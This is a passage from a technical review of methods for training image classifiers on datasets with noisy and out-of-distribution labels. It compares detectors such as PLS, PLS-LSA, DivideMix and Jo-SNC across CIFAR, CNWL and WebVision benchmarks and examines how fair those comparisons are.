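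Even if the matrix is known exactly, the labels alone can't always distinguish a foreign image from an ambiguous image of a known class, because the matrix has more rows than columns. In the example, an image that is 86% likely to be a wolf and 14% likely to be a dog would be labelled "wolf" 70% of the time, exactly like a foreign image. Xia and colleagues' claim that their estimator is unbiased applies to the matrix and doesn't remove this ambiguity.

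These are their accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 with foreign images from CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. T-Revision is a similar method without the extra row.

| r_in | r_out | Plain training | T-Revision | Best rival | Extended T, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

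The method clearly improves on plain training, even where its assumption about rare foreign images fails. Its lead over the best competing method is small and could be due to chance, since the paper's significance tests give p-values between 0.10 and 0.22 for these three rows.

Xia and colleagues left DivideMix and EvidentialMix out of the comparison, arguing that including them would be unfair because they combine several techniques. Sachdeva and colleagues got 91.8% from DivideMix and 93.4% from EvidentialMix, using the same type of network and the same noise rates and source of foreign images as in the second row.

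The researchers also trained networks on two large collections of celebrity photographs from the web and tested them on whether two pictures showed the same person. On the noisier collection, average accuracy over four test sets was 88.9% with plain training, 89.6% with either T-Revision or a single extended matrix, and 90.9% with three extended matrices. The row for foreign images made almost no difference on this collection. Nearly all the improvement over T-Revision came from using separate matrices for different groups of images.

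## Why does better detection not always give a better classifier?

Detection scores count every clean image as equally valuable and every bad image as equally harmful. But a classifier learns more from some images than from others, so a detector that makes fewer mistakes can still leave a worse training set if it removes more valuable clean images or keeps more harmful bad ones. Albert and colleagues found an example of this in 2024 with their linear detector, which draws a flat boundary through features learned without labels.

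### Fewer errors but lower accuracy

They compared detectors on the mini-ImageNet version of CNWL at 32×32 pixels. A new network trained with ordinary cross-entropy on only the images that a detector had judged clean. PLS judges images by the small-loss rule and RRL by the labels of their neighbours, and the linear detector learned its boundary from the verdicts of PLS. These are the averages of three runs, in percent:

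| Web noise | Measure | PLS | RRL | Linear detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Clean images kept | 81.9 | 94.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| 20% | Bad images caught | 50.9 | 22.3 | 80.5 | 100 |
| 20% | AUROC | 66.4 | 58.4 | 84.9 | 100 |
| 20% | Accuracy of the classifier | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| 80% | Clean images kept | 86.7 | 90.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
| 80% | Bad images caught | 29.5 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 100 |
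| 80% | AUROC | 58.1 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 80% | Accuracy of the classifier | 45.1 | 43.1 | 41.3 | 46.2 |

At 20% noise, the linear detector keeps about 3,000 more clean images than PLS and only 1,950 bad ones, compared with 4,910 for PLS. But the classifier trained on its selection is 0.9 points less accurate than the one trained on PLS's. At 80% noise, the linear detector again keeps more clean images and fewer bad ones, and its classifier is 3.8 points less accurate. The spread between runs was only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

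The AUROC figures add no information here because each equals the average of the two recall figures above it. Computing AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores gives this result. The figures describe each detector at a single threshold and don't show how well it ranks the images.

The recall figures at 80% noise imply that PLS kept 8,670 clean images and 28,200 bad ones, so about three quarters of the labels in its selection were still wrong. Training on that selection gave 45.1% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for no removal and 46.2% for perfect removal. If the recall figures describe the images that the classifier trained on, the 11,800 bad images that PLS removed must have caused most of the harm. The linear detector removed more bad images, 12,700, but gained less than three points.

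One possible reason is that PLS uses the label, while the linear detector uses only the image's features. An image passes the small-loss rule when the network gives its label a high probability, so many of the bad images that PLS keeps probably resemble the class on their label, as a coyote labelled "wolf" does. Such images tend to do little harm. The linear detector can't distinguish a coyote labelled "wolf" from a coyote labelled "ship". Albert and colleagues don't discuss this explanation.

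### Clean images on plain backgrounds

Their explanation is that the linear detector tends to confuse clean images on plain backgrounds, such as a hair slide photographed on white, with foreign objects on similar backgrounds. A classifier can learn a lot from such an image because nothing else in the frame could explain the label. For the same reason, the small-loss rule easily identifies it as clean.

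The evidence for this is partly visual. In *Supplementary material PLS-LSA*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues show rejected images from ten randomly chosen classes, including triceratops, snorkel and garbage truck, at 20% noise. In a training run that used both kinds of detector, the linear detector missed 40% of all clean images at the start and under 20% at the end. PLS or RRL recovered up to 80% of the clean images that the linear detector missed.

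They didn't count the plain-background images or measure how much those images contribute to accuracy. The most direct test would be to put only those images back into the linear detector's selection and train again.

Without that test, the explanation is hard to accept as complete at 80% noise. At that level, the linear detector rejects only about 490 of the 10,000 clean images, or five per class. With perfect removal, accuracy rises by 14 points between 10,000 and 40,000 clean images, about 7 points per doubling. Losing 5% of the clean images at random should therefore lower accuracy by around half a point. The rejected images would have to be far more useful for training than average to explain a gap of 3.8 points, so the bad images that the detector keeps probably contribute to the gap too.

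### Alternating between the two detectors

Because the two detectors make different mistakes, Albert and colleagues combined them in PLS-LSA (linear separation alternating), which uses the small-loss rule in odd epochs and the linear detector in even ones. The rest of the training follows PLS, including the weighted pseudo-labels for rejected images.

They also tried simpler combinations. The AND rule rejects an image only if both detectors flag it, and the OR rule rejects it if either does. In two other versions, one detector works for the first half of training and the other takes over for the second half. The table gives accuracy in percent on CNWL:

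| Detection during training | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss rule of PLS only | 62.3 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| Linear detector only | 63.0 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 47.1 |
| AND | 62.7 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| OR | 58.8 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 45.9 |
| Linear detector, then PLS | 62.9 | 59.9 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| PLS, then linear detector | 63.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 49.2 |
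| Alternating every epoch | 64.2 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 49.7 |
| Perfect knowledge of the noise | 64.1 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 50.2 |

The linear detector alone does better than the small-loss rule at 20% and 40% noise, and worse at 60% and 80%. This contradicts the paper's general statement that accuracy falls when the linear detector replaces the original one in PLS. The pseudo-labels may explain the difference from the first experiment, because if PLS wrongly rejects a picture of a hair slide, the network can still predict "hair slide" and learn from the picture.

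The OR rule is the worst choice at every noise level. It keeps only the images that both detectors accept, so it loses every clean image that either one rejects. The AND rule lets more bad images through and still does better by 0.5 to 4.3 points. In this setting, wrongly rejecting clean images harms the classifier more than accepting bad ones.

Starting with PLS gives better results than starting with the linear detector, but the difference is large only at 60% noise. Albert and colleagues suggest that the simple images matter less once the network has learned each class's basic features, which would fit their explanation about plain backgrounds.

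Alternating between the detectors every epoch was the best combination, 1.9 points above PLS at 20% noise and 1.0 above it at 80%. The paper's explanation is that alternating prevents confirmation bias, because an image that one detector wrongly rejects can return in the next epoch. Choosing the detector at random for each epoch worked equally well at 20% noise but was 1.2 points worse at 80%. Choosing at random for each image was worse at both levels, by 1.3 and 3.3 points.

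Perfect knowledge of the noise (last row of the table) improves PLS by only 1.5 to 2.3 points, which limits what any detector could add. Alternating already achieves most of that gain. At 20% noise it scores slightly higher than perfect knowledge, but the difference is within the spread between runs.

Some of the gain is also uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, Albert and colleagues gave PLS the same starting network and image alterations as PLS-LSA but left out the alternation. PLS-LSA was then better by 1.4 points at 20% noise and by only 0.2 points at 80%. A separate set of PLS-LSA runs at 80% noise scored 1.3 points higher than the runs in that experiment, so repeats of the same method differed by more than the 0.2-point gain.

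The idea seems to work outside PLS. Adding the alternation to ProMix, which trains two networks, raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.0% at 40% web noise and from 46.5% to 51.0% at 80%.

### Do rankings from inserted noise hold on web images?

Mixup does not detect bad labels, yet it beat seven of eight specialised methods on the first 50 classes of WebVision in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*. Only the paper's own method, DRPL, did better. The relabelling method on which DRPL builds reached 66.4% on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform ID noise, compared with 54.7% for mixup, but on WebVision it reached 76.5%, compared with 80.8% for mixup.

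The paper attributes the close results on WebVision partly to the dataset's low noise level, which earlier work estimated at about 20%. Mixup also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 without any noise, so it may have done well on WebVision only because lightly contaminated data resembles clean data. Class-dependent out-of-distribution images resemble the noise in WebVision more closely than uniform errors do. When 30% of the images in ImageNet32 were of this kind, mixup, the relabelling method and the method of Arazo and colleagues scored within 1.5 points of one another.

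Mixup isn't a safe default for heavy noise. In Albert and colleagues' 2021 tests on CIFAR-100, its best accuracy was about three percentage points lower than plain training's when 80% of the images were bad.

More recent results show similar changes in how methods rank. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* reports results for NCE, which judges images by their neighbours, and CA2C, a 2025 method that trains two networks in different ways. NCE led CA2C by eight points on CIFAR80N-O with r_in = 0.64, but CA2C led by an average of 2.6 points on three web datasets of aircraft, birds and cars. The web experiments also used a larger, pretrained network, which may account for part of the reversal.

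### Results on real web datasets up to 2026

Most papers train on mini-WebVision and test on ImageNet's validation images for the same 50 classes. These are the accuracies in percent for two common network designs, with a dash where the papers give no result:

| Method | Networks used for testing | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | One | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| DivideMix (2020) | Two | 75.2 | 74.4 |
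| DSOS (2021) | One | 74.4 | – |
| DSOS (2021) | Two | 75.9 | – |
| PLS (2022) | One | 76.2 | – |
| SNCF (2022) | Two | 77.1 | – |
| PLS-LSA (2024) | One | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| PLS-LSA (2024) | Two | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Jo-SNC (2026) | One | 80.1 | 80.2 |

The Jo-SNC paper leaves PLS-LSA out of its comparison, which makes Jo-SNC's lead look larger than it is. With PLS-LSA included, the lead on Inception-ResNet-v2 falls from almost four points to 1.8 over one PLS-LSA network and 0.9 over two. On ResNet-50, two PLS-LSA networks score slightly higher than Jo-SNC.

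The test set has only 2,500 images, so 0.4 points is about ten images. The test labels also contain errors, as Volkov and colleagues showed when they rechecked ImageNet.

The fine-grained web datasets contain 13,503 pictures of aircraft, 18,388 of birds and 21,448 of cars. All the methods below used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

| Method | Web-Aircraft | Web-Bird | Web-Car |
|---|---|---|---|
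| Plain training | 60.8 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| DivideMix | 82.5 | 74.4 | 84.3 |
| Jo-SRC | 82.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| PLS | 87.6 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| PLS-LSA, one network | 87.7 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| PLS-LSA, two networks | 88.4 | 79.8 | 87.2 |
| CA2C | 87.7 | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| Jo-SNC | 88.0 | 82.8 | 90.6 |

Every method is far better than plain training, but the newest ones score similarly. Jo-SNC correctly classifies about 9 more of the 3,333 aircraft test images than CA2C, and about 16 more of the 5,794 bird images. Its lead on cars is more convincing, at about 117 of 8,041 images. Two PLS-LSA networks do best on aircraft but are about three points behind Jo-SNC on birds and cars. Label smoothing may explain part of that difference, since Jo-SNC uses it and it helps greatly on these datasets.

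Alternating the detectors adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points to PLS here. Albert and colleagues say that contrastive learning has trouble producing good features for such similar classes, which would weaken the linear detector.

### Choosing the epoch and the settings

Reporting the best epoch can reverse a ranking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SelectMix*, compared variants of mixup on CIFAR-10 with ID noise. Their own method, SelectMix, mixes each suspect image with one from a class to which it may belong. The "last" figures are averages over the final ten epochs:

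| Method | 20% uniform noise, best / last | 80% uniform noise, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.1 / 82.3 | 31.8 / 17.5 |
| Mixup | 91.6 / 87.0 | 56.9 / 21.6 |
| GuideMix | 93.6 / 84.3 | 57.0 / 44.7 |
| SelectMix | 92.6 / 92.5 | 44.4 / 42.1 |

At 20% noise, GuideMix is one point ahead of SelectMix at the best epoch but eight points behind at the end of training. At 80% noise, mixup leads SelectMix by 12 points at the best epoch but trails it by 20 at the end. The choice of epoch can also change the comparison under web noise, though by less. In 2021 tests on mini-ImageNet with 30% web noise, Albert and colleagues found DSOS 1.5 points ahead of the next-best method in best accuracy but only 0.7 ahead in last accuracy.

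Clean images can also influence the results through the choice of settings. For this reason, *Towards Robust Learning* calls direct comparison with DivideMix's published results unfair. Its own experiments use no validation set, on the grounds that anyone with clean labelled images could train on them and treat the rest as unlabelled.

The settings of Jo-SNC also vary between datasets. Label smoothing takes between 0.3 and 0.8 of the label away from the given class. The default loss weights for synthetic noise were chosen after a comparison of test accuracies, so the results on those tests are probably a little optimistic.

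A more realistic option is to tune on held-out images with noisy labels, as Pickler and colleagues did in their benchmark of detectors. If a share r of the labels is wrong, the errors are uniform over C classes, and a is the true accuracy, the expected agreement with the noisy labels is

agreement = a(1 − r) + (1 − a) r / (C − 1)

With ten classes and 40% random label noise, a classifier with 90% true accuracy agrees with 54.4% of the labels and one with 80% agrees with 48.9%, so the better classifier still scores higher. The ranking can reverse when the errors follow a pattern. If people have labelled most snowy wolves "fox", a network that repeats the mistake will score higher on the noisy validation labels than one that classifies the wolves correctly.

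### Two networks, pretraining and borrowed results

Averaging the predictions of two networks usually improves accuracy, regardless of how the method handles noise. For DSOS trained on mini-WebVision, adding a second network raised accuracy on ImageNet's validation images by 1.5 points. One DSOS network scores below DivideMix, which uses two networks, but two DSOS networks score above it.

Many methods also let the two networks help each other during training. Albert and colleagues tested whether this adds anything beyond the averaging. On CNWL, two PLS-LSA networks trained independently reached 66.2% accuracy together at 20% noise and 50.6% at 80%, 2.2 and 3.1 points above the average single network. The best form of cooperation they tested added another 0.5 and 1.3 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. It did significantly improve the individual networks, by 0.8 and 1.6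 points.

Pretraining can have an even larger effect. Starting DivideMix from a network trained by contrastive learning raised its ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images from 74.4% to 78.6%. This gain is nearly twice DivideMix's own advantage over mixup.

Starting from CLIP matters even more. After fine-tuning a CLIP network on WebVision images, mixup reached 83.8%, PLS 85.1% and PLS-LSA 85.2%. PLS-LSA with two ResNet-50 networks and no CLIP pretraining reached 83.2% on mini-WebVision's own validation images. With CLIP pretraining, PLS-LSA, the strongest noise-handling method, was only 1.4 points better than mixup. The difference was larger on CNWL at 80% noise, where mixup reached 78.9% and PLS-LSA 82.2%.

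Like the PLS paper, the 2024 paper by Albert and colleagues includes borrowed results that seem too low for a fair comparison. They list 75.4% for mixup on mini-WebVision's validation images, but their own run reached 78.0%, which is also higher than the borrowed 77.3% for DivideMix. On CNWL at 20% noise, they list DivideMix at 51.0%, well below their own plain training.

Their mini-WebVision experiments also show how much PLS-LSA depends on contrastive pretraining and strong image alterations. The full method reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% without the pretraining, 79.0% without the alterations and 76.8% without either. The last figure is below their own run of mixup. They didn't report a version that kept both additions but didn't alternate, so we don't know how much alternating contributed on this dataset.

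### Training time

In 2021, Albert and colleagues timed five methods over 100 epochs of training on mini-WebVision, all on RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. ELR is Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation method from 2020, and ELR+ is its two-network version.

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Mixup | 15.75 hours |
| ELR | 17.5 hours |
| DSOS | 18.75 hours |
| ELR+ | 46.75 hours |
| DivideMix | 83 hours |

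Even two DSOS networks take 37.5 hours to train, less than half the time of DivideMix. DivideMix's training time also depends on the data, because it repeats the images in its unlabelled set and the length of an epoch changes with how many images it flags.

Much of the computation in newer methods can be in pretraining, where it is easy to overlook. PLS-LSA needs 400 epochs of contrastive learning before its 130 epochs of classifier training on mini-WebVision, and 1,000 before 200 on CNWL. Memory can also be a limit. Albert and colleagues could test ProMix on WebVision only at 32×32 pixels because they didn't have enough graphics memory to run it at full resolution.
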